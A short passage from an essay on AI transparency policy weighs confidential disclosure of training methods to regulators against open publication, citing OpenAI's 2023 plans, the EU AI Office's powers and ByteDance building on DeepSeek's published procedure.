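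Under confidential disclosure, only regulators or chosen researchers would see the methods. This carries the least risk of speeding up a race or helping attackers, provided the recipients can keep the information secure. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to give more third parties technical details of GPT-4 so that they could advise it on how much to publish. But OpenAI set no deadline and could choose the recipients. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office can demand documentation and fine a developer that refuses.

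Regulators could use such documents to check a company's account of a failure, including whether a reward caused it. But they would need staff who can understand the material and, as with confidential audits, the public would have to trust the regulators' judgement. Confidential disclosure also doesn't help anyone who wants to build on the method. The ByteDance team could improve on DeepSeek's procedure because DeepSeek had published it, and the team then published its improvements so that others could use them.
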